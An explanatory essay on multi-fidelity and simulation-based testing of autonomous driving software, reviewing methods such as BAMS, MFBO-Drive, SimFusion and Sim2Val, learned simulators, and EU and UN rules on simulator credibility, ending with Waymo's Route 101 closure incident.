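Waymo starts instead from a large archive of recorded driving. It can take any segment, put its newest software in control and simulate what would have happened. The archive is too large to simulate in full for every release, so the company has to choose which segments to run. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) describes BAMS, a method developed at Waymo that chooses segments both to find failures that engineers can fix and to estimate the failure rate.

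A neural network first turns each segment's road layout, traffic and vehicle motion into a short list of numbers, 12 in the experiment, so that similar situations lie close together. A Gaussian process on these numbers predicts each segment's score, which in the experiment is based on the shortest time to collision. If the prediction for segment x is μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x), and a score at or below γ counts as a failure, the probability of failure is

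p(x) = Φ((γ − μ(x)) / σ(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The uncertainty about whether x fails is p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is zero when the answer is certain and greatest when p(x) is one half. Let U be the average of this quantity over the whole archive. Sinha and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated failure rate cannot exceed U. BAMS therefore looks for the test with the highest value of

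(U now − U expected after the test) / cost of the test

Since U is an average over all segments, a test that settles the outcome for many similar segments is more useful than one that settles it for a single unusual segment. The search therefore tends towards common situations whose outcome is still in doubt.

BAMS models the less accurate simulator's score as the accurate simulator's score plus an error term. The error has its own Gaussian process, with a mean of zero.

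To see when a cheap run is good value, take one segment and leave out its neighbours and the failure threshold. Let s be the current variance of the accurate score, v the variance of the cheap simulator's error, and c the price of a cheap run if an accurate one costs 1. An accurate run removes all of s. A cheap run removes s²/(s + v), so it removes more per unit of cost if

v < s(1/c − 1)

In Waymo's experiment, a less accurate run uses 5/32 as much of the budget as an accurate one, so it is the better choice as long as its error variance, v, is less than 5.4 times s. As testing goes on, s shrinks while v stays the same, so accurate runs eventually become the better choice. Repeating the less accurate run on the same segment doesn't help, because in the model its error is a fixed property of the segment.

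Choosing each segment requires comparing every candidate with every other segment, which takes about two billion comparisons in an archive the size of Waymo's test set. Sinha and colleagues split the archive into six clusters and chose segments within each, which made selection 17 times as fast.

### What the cheap runs contributed

The experiment used a public Waymo dataset of 44,911 segments, each with 32 simulated runs. Sinha and colleagues counted near-accidents as failures and set the threshold so that 1% of segments, about 449, qualified. An accurate test used all 32 runs of a segment, and a less accurate one used five picked at random.

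Each method had a budget of 50 accurate tests, or the equivalent computation in less accurate ones, to learn where the failures were. It then drew about 2,250 segments for accurate testing, favouring those with a higher predicted chance of failure, and used importance weights to estimate the failure rate. Recall is the share of all failing segments that this final sample contained. The last column gives the variance of the estimated rate, divided by the square of the true rate and multiplied by 100.

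| How the method learned | Recall | Relative variance × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, random scores | 0.05 | 13.5 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| Gaussian process, random accurate tests | 0.37 | 5.7 |
| Gaussian process, random tests of both kinds | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Gaussian process, chosen accurate tests | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| BAMS: chosen tests of both kinds | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Random sampling tested 2,250 segments, or 5% of the archive, and so found 5% of the failures. BAMS found about 230 of the 449 failures. Much of the improvement came from the Gaussian process, which raised recall to 0.37 even when it learned from randomly chosen tests. Adding tests that take little compute raised recall by a further 9 to 12 percentage points, and choosing the tests carefully added 2 to 5 points.

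For estimating the failure rate, choosing tests carefully mattered more than adding low-fidelity ones. Once the algorithm was choosing its tests, adding low-fidelity tests lowered the variance only from 0.97 to 0.85, and the second figure has a standard error of 0.12. A developer who wanted only the failure rate would have gained little from the second level of fidelity.

The paper's comparison with random sampling also somewhat favors BAMS. It reports that BAMS reduced the variance about 15-fold, but the reduction is about fivefold compared with ordinary random sampling. Drawing 2,250 segments with equal probability should give a relative variance of (1 − p)/(np), which is 4.4 on the table's scale, rather than the baseline's 13.5. The baseline probably did worse because it gave every segment a random score and sampled according to the scores, which makes the weights vary for no benefit.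 BAMS measured the rate to within about 9%, while ordinary random sampling would have measured it to within 21%.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment used only one simulator. The five-run and 32-run tests of a segment share the same software, sensors, physics and traffic, so any failure that appears in the full set can also appear among the five. The five-run test is therefore noisy, but it can reveal every kind of failure that the full test can. Sinha and colleagues mention simulators that need less computation and would differ in substance, such as one in which other road users don't react to the car, or one that runs a simplified copy of the driving software. An error term with an average of zero might fit those much less well, because a simulator that leaves out a cause of failure is wrong in the same direction every time.

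Some other choices make the problem easier than the one a developer faces. Sinha and colleagues scored each segment by the 25th percentile of its 32 results, to keep a few unusual runs from dominating. A segment in which the software comes close to a crash once in 32 runs therefore passes, although a safety engineer might want to see it. They also tuned the number of low-compute runs, the number of clusters and the sampling formula on the same dataset, for which they already had every result, whereas a developer testing a new release would not.

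The low-fidelity tests used only the first 50 units of the budget, about 2% of the total. They helped target the other 2,250 tests but did not replace any of them.

### Lowering the frame rate

A tester can also reduce the computation a single simulator needs by lowering its settings. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) varied the frame rate of MetaDrive, the simple simulator whose results were so repeatable in their study of flaky tests. Their method, MFBO-Drive, can run a scenario at 10, 20, 30 or 60 frames per second, and the computation required rises in proportion. At 10 frames per second, the car from the crosswalk example would travel 1.1 metres between updates.

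Osikowicz and colleagues first measured how much the frame rate affects test results. They gave each of 1,000 random scenarios a driving score from 0 to 1, which fell with every collision and with time spent out of lane. In 92.5% of the scenarios, the score changed by less than 0.05 from one frame rate to the next. The remaining 7.5% are probably the ones a tester cares about most, because a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a crash that appears at one frame rate and not at the next will usually change the score by far more than 0.05. They looked for features, such as particular road shapes, that would identify the sensitive scenarios in advance, but found none.

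MFBO-Drive therefore learns the sensitivity from data. A surrogate predicts the score of each scenario at each frame rate. The algorithm picks a scenario that looks bad or uncertain at 60 frames per second and runs it at the lowest frame rate whose predicted score is close enough to the prediction for 60. With 10% probability, it uses the highest frame rate regardless. In preliminary tests without this rule, the search relied too heavily on runs at low frame rates and settled on misleading scenarios.

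A Gaussian process was unsuitable as the surrogate. Each scenario consisted of 461 numbers, many of them codes for categories such as road type, and the Gaussian process predicted much worse than a constant guess at the average. BAMS avoids this problem by compressing each segment to 12 numbers. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 83% of the variation. That figure may be too high, because every scenario appeared in the data at four frame rates. If the random splits put some of the four versions in the training set and others in the test set, the training data already contained nearly the right answers.

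In the main experiment, each method made 50 searches for the worst of 100,000 scenarios, with a budget equal to 100 full-rate runs per search. Averaged over the whole budget, the gap between the worst scenario found and the actual worst was 16.8% smaller with MFBO-Drive than with Bayesian optimisation at full rate only. The advantage was clear after a sixth of the budget, no longer statistically significant after a third, and gone by the end.

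Beard and Baheri's two-way method also lost its lead once the tester knew the grid well. This fits the BAMS calculation, in which a run that takes little computing is most useful while the tester knows little. Low frame rates can help find the dangerous part of a large space quickly, but identifying the exact worst scenario requires the accurate setting. MetaDrive is also fast to begin with, and Osikowicz and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluation at a minute per run would take 160 days of computing.

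### Predicting when two simulators will agree

SimFusion uses two separate simulators, one clearly more realistic than the other. Sorokin and colleagues reason that a surrogate's task is hard because it has to imitate the combined behaviour of perception, planning, control and traffic. They address the easier question of whether a test's verdict would differ between the slow simulator and the fast one.

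Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether both would give the same pass-or-fail result. An evolutionary search then generated new scenarios, which ran in the faster simulator if the classifier put the probability of agreement above 0.8 and in the slower one otherwise. The search used these results to generate the next scenarios. At the end, they reran the failures from the faster simulator in the slower one and counted only those that recurred.

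The experiments tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini had to handle a pedestrian crossing the road and a slower vehicle cutting in, with CARLA as the high-fidelity simulator. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a busy highway, with BeamNG as the high-fidelity simulator. The low-fidelity simulators gave the software the true positions of obstacles and used simpler physics. One baseline ran every test in the high-fidelity simulator. Another used a surrogate model trained on high-fidelity runs, and skipped the simulation when the surrogate predicted a pass or fail with high confidence.

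The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search, followed by the number of scenarios that the search evaluated.

| Scenario | High fidelity only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion | SimFusion's share of cheap runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 76 of 360 | 164 of 310 | 247 of 410 | 41% |
| Vehicle cutting in | 129 of 320 | 88 of 825 | 177 of 305 | 28% |
| Highway lane change | 16 of 70 | 37 of 267 | 44 of 118 | 54% |

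Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as high-fidelity testing and 1.6 times as many as surrogate-assisted testing. The ratio to high-fidelity testing ranged from 1.4 for the vehicle cutting in to 3.2 for the pedestrian. Searching only in the low-fidelity simulator found few confirmed failures, an average of 17, 0 and 6, even though it evaluated more scenarios than high-fidelity testing in every case.

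On the cut-in scenario, the surrogate evaluated more than twice as many scenarios as high-fidelity testing but found a third fewer failures, and one of its searches found only 15. This can happen when a surrogate's predictions for a region are wrong but have high confidence, because the search may then move elsewhere without any runs in that region to correct them.

### Where the extra failures came from

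Speed explains little of SimFusion's advantage over high-fidelity testing. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion found 38% more failures despite evaluating slightly fewer scenarios. In the pedestrian scenario, it evaluated 14% more scenarios and found more than three times as many failures. It evaluated many more scenarios (69%) only in the lane-change case, where the low-fidelity simulator was four times as fast, and even there the number of failures rose by a much larger percentage.

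The larger effect is that a higher share of SimFusion's scenarios failed. With the pedestrian, for instance, 60% failed, compared with about 20% in high-fidelity testing. All the methods used the same evolutionary search, so the difference must come from the scores that guided it. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator gives the search a different landscape and that SimFusion benefits from both. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

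Sorokin and colleagues tested what the classifier adds by replacing it with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found 17% more failures than the random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. The differences were statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the gains come from the learned prediction and not merely from having two simulators.

SimFusion found an average of 44 failures in the lane-change scenario. If that is 22% more than the random version found, the random version found about 36. High-fidelity testing found 16. Choosing a simulator at random therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement over high-fidelity testing, and the classifier for only about 30%. At least with these systems, a developer could get most of the benefit without training anything.

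The failures may also be similar to one another. Sorokin and colleagues took all the failures that any of the methods found and grouped similar ones into clusters. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion's failures covered 94% of the clusters, compared with 60% for high-fidelity testing. But they were spread much less evenly, with an entropy of 43% against 80%, so many of the 247 failures per search were probably very similar. The coverage figure does not account for kinds of failure that all the methods missed.

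### Agreement mostly means that nothing happened

The two simulators gave the same pass or fail result in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, in which the car drove safely, because both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

Almost all scenarios that failed in one simulator passed in the other. For Autoware Mini, the two simulators gave different results in 21.5% of scenarios and another 1.7% failed in both, so 23.2% failed in at least one. About 7% of those failed in both. For FrenetiX, the share was about 4%.

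(The paper's text and one of its footnotes conflict on which simulator reported most of the unmatched failures. It is therefore unclear whether the cheap simulators mainly missed failures or mainly produced spurious ones.)

This is a poor basis for any method that uses the low-fidelity simulator to locate failures. In the importance-sampling example, a low-fidelity model that missed three quarters of the failures reduced the number of runs by only 17%.

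Because the simulators often agree on passes, the classifier's task also looks easier than it is. For Autoware Mini, a rule that always predicted agreement would be right 78.5% of the time. The trained classifiers were hardly better: when they predicted agreement, they were right 79% of the time in the pedestrian scenario and 80% in the cut-in scenario. The FrenetiX classifier improved more on the rule, at 74% against 62.3%. The threshold of 0.8 makes SimFusion more cautious than these figures imply, but the figures may help explain why a random choice did nearly as well as SimFusion.

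SimFusion can also miss failures when it uses the faster simulator. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed there in the slower simulator, and 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed. SimFusion sent about 1,000 scenarios to the faster simulator over its six pedestrian searches, so it may have missed up to 200 failures, compared with the 1,481 it found.

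That tradeoff is good for an engineer who wants to find faults to repair, but not for one who wants to argue that the car is safe, because up to a fifth of the passes supporting that argument could be wrong. SimFusion's results also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since its evolutionary search is designed to favor dangerous scenarios.

### When the training pays for itself

The small gap in speed between the simulators limits how much computing time any such method can save. When a low-fidelity run is only 1.8 times as fast as a high-fidelity one, even running every scenario in the low-fidelity simulator would cut computing time by no more than 44%. At four times the speed, the limit is 75%. SimFusion made 31% fewer high-fidelity runs than high-fidelity testing, but used part of the time saved on low-fidelity runs.

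The classifier's training data also takes time to collect. For Autoware Mini, running the paired scenarios took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one three-hour search. Sorokin and colleagues divide this time across six searches, which raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. Surrogate-assisted testing took 99 seconds per confirmed failure, including its own training.

If only one search were run, the full 7.4 hours would be spread over about 247 failures, and each would take 152 seconds to find. High-fidelity testing, which needs no training, found a failure in the pedestrian scenario every 142 seconds. SimFusion would therefore be slightly slower for one search but clearly faster from the second on, when the average would drop to about 98 seconds per failure. These times exclude the high-fidelity reruns needed to confirm failures from the low-fidelity simulator,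 which would delay the break-even point somewhat.

All six searches tested the same version of the software. A new release can change how the car reacts to a detailed sensor image without changing how it reacts to the true positions of obstacles, and then the two simulators' results may match on different scenarios than before. A developer who retrained the classifier for every release would need at least two searches per release to recover the 7.4 hours spent on it. One who kept the old classifier would save that time, but would have to rerun some of the scenarios the car passed in the simple simulator in the detailed one to check whether the classifier's predictions still held.

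## 2025 and 2026: testing simulators against real driving

SimFusion assumes that the slower simulator's results are correct, as do most methods that combine two simulators. Whether that assumption holds depends on the *reality gap*, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the real world. To measure the gap, testers need pairs of runs in which the same software drives through the same scene, once on a real road and once in the simulator.

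### The same scene, driven twice

Biagiola and colleagues relied on an early comparison of simulated and real driving to choose their digital twin, but that comparison covered only lane-keeping by a small model car.

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated driving for a full-size car at NVIDIA, using 138 recorded drives through intersections and 75 along curving roads. An internal simulator reconstructed each scene from the recording, and the same driving software drove through it again. For each real drive and its simulated version, they measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the car's average distance from the centre of its lane. The correlation between the real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both measures.

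They also tested a four-legged robot, measuring how far its velocity strayed from the commanded velocity over two seconds. Across 200 pairs the correlation was 0.07, so the simulator was almost useless for predicting which commands the robot would follow badly.

The car simulator rebuilt the recorded intersection and the vehicles in it, while the robot simulator received only the commanded velocity. Much of the car's high correlation may therefore come from the recording. If the nearest vehicle is 3 metres away at one intersection and 30 metres away at another, any simulator that places vehicles at their recorded positions will get that difference roughly right, even if it models the car itself poorly.

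A high correlation can also leave errors large enough to matter for safety. The variances that Luo and colleagues report imply that the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 (presumably metres) across intersections. Even at 0.995, the highest correlation they give, a prediction based on the simulated distance would typically be off by 12 × √(1 − 0.995²), or about 1.2 metres, which in a close pass can be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

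Correlation also does not detect a constant error. If a simulator always placed the nearest vehicle two metres too far away, the correlation would be perfect, but a real collision would appear in the simulator as a two-metre gap.

### Simulators made from recordings

NVIDIA's simulator starts from recorded driving instead of a hand-built virtual town. The simplest method of this kind is log replay, in which new software controls the car while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The traffic is real, and replaying it takes little computation.

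Problems arise when the new software drives differently from the recorded driver. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 11.2 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the recorded driver did not. The car behind still follows its recorded path, so it hits the braking car after 2.7 seconds. This failure is spurious because a real driver would have slowed down.

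Testers can avoid such crashes by letting the other road users react, but then a model of human behaviour replaces part of the recording. Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches on nuPlan, a public driving dataset, using fixed traffic as the less computationally demanding simulation and reactive traffic as the more demanding one. The correlation between the two was 0.79 for one measure of the car's path near long vehicles, and about 0.43 for how often the time to collision fell below one second at intersections. Both are simulations, so neither correlation measures the reality gap. But the correlation was lower for the measure that is closer to a crash, where other people's reactions probably matter most.

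Software that drives from images also needs new sensor data, because a car that takes a different path would record the street from a different position. Reconstruction methods build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the recording and render the new view. One such method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to the original images. According to Waymo, purely reconstructive methods break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never recorded what the new view should show.

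In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that generates the missing parts. It builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulated car's path, rearrange the road and other road users, or describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

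The simulated scenes go well beyond what a fleet can record. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a truck facing the wrong way across the road.

### Do learned simulators escape the dilemma?

A learned simulator could, in principle, be both realistic and fast. The published evidence doesn't show whether this one is.

Waymo writes that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable, and that a more efficient version of the model runs them with a "dramatic reduction in compute". The announcement gives no figure for the reduction, though one caption describes the efficient version as running in real time. That is fast enough to examine selected scenes in detail, but a search or an estimate over millions of runs would still need many machines or the approximate methods.

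Waymo calls the simulations hyper-realistic but publishes no measurement of their accuracy. A simulation can also look realistic to a person without giving a detector realistic input. Lidar readings depend on how a surface reflects laser light, which ordinary video does not record, so the model has to infer the readings an elephant would produce, even though the sensor may never have scanned one.

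Waymo could check the model on scenes that resemble recorded ones by generating the sensor data for a recorded drive and comparing it with the recording. It can't make this comparison for events that were never recorded, but it could test the model indirectly by leaving some unusual recorded events out of the training data and seeing how well the model reproduces them. Engineers would still have to decide how well the results apply to unusual events the fleet has not encountered.

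A prompt also gives no probability for the scene it describes. An engineer can ask for a tornado without knowing how often a Waymo car will meet one, but adaptive stress testing and importance sampling both need that number. Generated scenes are therefore better suited to falsification. If the car behaves badly in front of the elephant, an engineer can judge from what it did whether the fault would matter on a real road.

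### What a correlation is worth

Luo and colleagues use the simulator to make an estimate from real tests more precise, rather than to replace those tests. They do this with a standard statistical technique called *control variates*.

Let F be the result of a real test and G the simulator's result for the same scene. The tester has n such pairs and k further scenes that ran only in the simulator, with results G′. The estimate of the real-world average is

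μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

The constant β sets how much weight the simulator gets. The simulated result appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so any constant error in the simulator cancels. With β = 0, the estimate is the plain average of the real tests.

The intersection drives show how the correction works. The 138 real drives had an average closest distance of 10.6. The 781 additional simulated scenes had a smaller average than the simulated versions of those 138 drives, which suggests that the real drives happened to be slightly easier than typical. The correction therefore lowered the estimate to 9.6. It also reduced the 95% margin of error from about 2.0 to about 0.8.

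The variance of the estimate is Var(F − βG)/n + β² Var(G)/k. The value of β that minimises it is (k/(k + n)) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), and substituting that value gives

Var(μ̂) = (1/n)(1 − (k/(k + n))ρ²) Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Without the simulator, the variance would be Var(F)/n, so the term in brackets contains the whole benefit. The table applies the formula to 138 pairs and 781 simulated scenes. Its last column assumes unlimited simulation.

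| Correlation ρ | Cut in variance | Real tests that would be as precise | The same with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 84% | 870 | 13,800 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 443 | 726 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 236 | 271 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 175 | 184 |
| 0.07 | 0.4% | 139 | 139 |

Luo and colleagues report slightly lower figures for the intersections: a reduction of 82.9%, equivalent to 807 real tests. These figures follow from the variances they measured, which correspond to a correlation closer to 0.99 than to 0.995. With either set of figures, using the simulator was equivalent to adding more than 600 real drives.

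With a correlation of 0.5, the same simulator would have been worth 37 drives, and no number of further simulations could raise that above 46. Running a fast simulator more often helps only up to a limit set by its accuracy, and at moderate accuracy the tester reaches that limit quickly.

### Raising the correlation

Where the raw correlation is low, Luo and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated measures and features of the scene, then use its prediction in place of G. On the nuPlan intersections, with 565 pairs and 1,320 additional simulations, the direct method cut the variance by up to 22% and the learned version by up to 35%. The network could learn partly from other kinds of scene, so training it did not have to use up the pairs needed for the estimate.

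For the four-legged robot, the network raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to running roughly 6% more real tests. The paper puts the saving at 38% because it calculates that 145 pairs would give the same precision as 200. But this version of the method had already used 50 pairs to train the network, which brings the total to 195.

### Averages and crashes

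All of these results concern average performance, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge may not capture what matters for safety. They leave rare extremes to future work.

The formula also applies to estimating a failure rate, a harder problem, if F and G are 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If failures are rare and equally common on the road and in the simulator, the correlation is almost exactly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. A simulator that reproduces half of them has a correlation of about 0.5 and cuts the variance by 21%. One that reproduces a quarter cuts it by only 5%. A quarter is roughly the largest share of failures that the two simulators in the SimFusion experiments had in common.

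Even that assumes the tester knows the correlation. If the true failure rate is one in a million, 138 real drives will almost certainly include no failures. Every F is then zero, so the estimated covariance and β are also zero, and the method returns a failure rate of zero no matter how many crashes occurred in the simulator.

The paper's guarantees also assume that the paired and the simulated scenes both come from the distribution of conditions in which the car will operate. But Luo and colleagues point out that developers tend to keep and replay interesting drives. If the additional simulated scenes are harder than ordinary driving, the estimate will be too pessimistic, and more simulation will make it look more certain without correcting it. They suggest treating deliberate selection as a form of importance sampling and correcting for it with weights.

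New software releases are a further difficulty, because all the car pairs came from one version of the driving software. After an update, the developer can rerun the simulations overnight, but the real half of each pair still shows what the old version did. Luo and colleagues list extending the method to changing software as future work. For now, a developer has to collect new road data for each release or assume that the old relationship between simulator and road still holds.

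### What a European regulator asks for

Anyone using simulation as evidence for approving a car must persuade an authority that the simulator is accurate enough. This evidence is called a *credibility assessment*, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out in detail what it must contain for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer puts the material in a "simulation handbook" and keeps the handbook up to date for as long as it uses the simulator.

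| Subject | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|
| Releases | Every change to the simulator, and which version produced which results |
| People | Why the teams that validate and use the simulator are competent to do so |
| Input data | The data behind the models, how well they cover what the simulator imitates, and how the manufacturer calibrated the models |
| Output data | The scenarios and results, how much random models vary, and how to rerun them exactly |
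| Assumptions and scope | The fidelity required, known limitations, and why the permitted difference from reality is acceptable |
| Criticality | How severe the consequences of an error could be, and how far the results influence the driving system |
| Verification | Checks for faults in the code, estimates of numerical error, and the parameters that affect results most |
| Validation | The measures, targets and scenarios used to compare the simulator with reality, and the results |
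| Uncertainty | Uncertainty in inputs, parameters and model structure, and its effect on the results |

Several of these requirements address faults that researchers have found in simulators. The estimates of numerical error would have to cover the effects of a coarse time step or rounded speeds. To describe uncertainty in the structure of its models, a manufacturer should compare different modelling approaches where possible. Borg and colleagues made such a comparison with PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

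A simulator like CARLA would have difficulty meeting the regulation's rule on exact reruns, because its runs can diverge even with a fixed random seed. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator "will perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No finite set of comparisons can establish this, and the claim is least plausible for rare events that a generative model produces.

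The regulation sets no numerical standard for how accurate a simulator has to be. The manufacturer defines the correlation threshold while analysing the simulator, justifies the tolerance for the purpose of the test, and shows that the simulator meets the threshold. The approval authority must assess the documents and may carry out physical tests to check the simulator. The manufacturer must add safety margins depending on how uncertain the results are, but the regulation does not set their size either.

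Leaving the number out is reasonable, because one threshold for everything would be arbitrary. A correlation of 0.99 for the distance to other vehicles, for example, would be no evidence that the simulator reproduces a lidar's mistakes in fog. But without a set number, two manufacturers can choose different measures and different thresholds, and both can pass. An authority needs considerable expertise to tell a demanding threshold from one chosen because it is easy to meet.

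The rules initially covered vehicles in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added technical requirements for automated valet parking so that vehicles with this feature could be approved in unlimited numbers, but it did not change the credibility provisions. Parking is easier to validate because the maximum speed is 30 kilometres per hour and an authority can physically test the specified manoeuvres.

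### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that they have the same technical requirements but different legal effects. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval in one participating country counts in the others. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through national law, so countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles can also use it.

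UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters of the Global Technical Regulation. Support does not oblige a country to copy the regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each signatory is expected to start incorporating part or all of the text, and one that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

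Under the new rules, an automated car must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. The manufacturer has to argue this in a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, each supported by evidence. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real driving. Simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of every simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

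UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a human driver, already had an annex on credibility assessments. With these systems, though, the driver is still responsible for noticing problems that simulation did not reveal.

In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, writes that under the draft, manufacturers would have to record their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft required quality to be proportionate to the risk but set no level of fidelity or accuracy threshold. rFpro sells detailed simulators and gains from strict documentation rules, but London's reading fits the official account. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*,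 the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

London suspects that the drafters left out a threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends so much on its configuration that products are extremely hard to compare. An industry group is working on common measures of simulation quality. The UN's discussions are also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the issues outstanding at a workshop on whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations.

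Authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests as well as documents, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft. How strict the rules are in practice will probably depend on how often authorities use these powers and whether they have people who can question a manufacturer's choice of threshold.

### A construction closure on Route 101

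In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, partly because three of them had entered the construction closure on Route 101. Waymo already had a large archive of recorded drives and a simulator that can change a road's layout.

Public reports do not show what Waymo had simulated, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the simulators failed. The possible explanations imply quite different faults.

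Waymo may never have simulated a closure laid out like this one, in which case its choice of scenarios was at fault and a more realistic simulator would not have helped. It may have simulated one with cones and signs that were easier to recognise than on the real road, and missed the failure because of the reality gap. Or the software may handle most closures correctly and a few badly. If it mishandled one closure in 50, a hundred simulated closures would still have a 13% chance of showing no failure. Waymo might also have seen the problem in simulation and judged it rare enough to accept.

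Waymo is well placed to find out because its cars recorded the scene. It can reconstruct the closure and run the software version that was driving that day. If the simulated car drives into the closure again, the simulator captures whatever caused the mistake, and Waymo can use the reconstruction to test a repair. If the simulated car stops or changes lanes, the simulator is missing something, and passing the same test would be little evidence that a repair works.

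European rules would require part of this comparison. A manufacturer must report every year on how its vehicles perform in service, and show that the record is consistent with the safety assessment made before they went on sale. It must also report within a month any driving outside the conditions the system was designed for, which could include driving in a closed construction zone. These reports go to the approval authorities and the Commission, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them.
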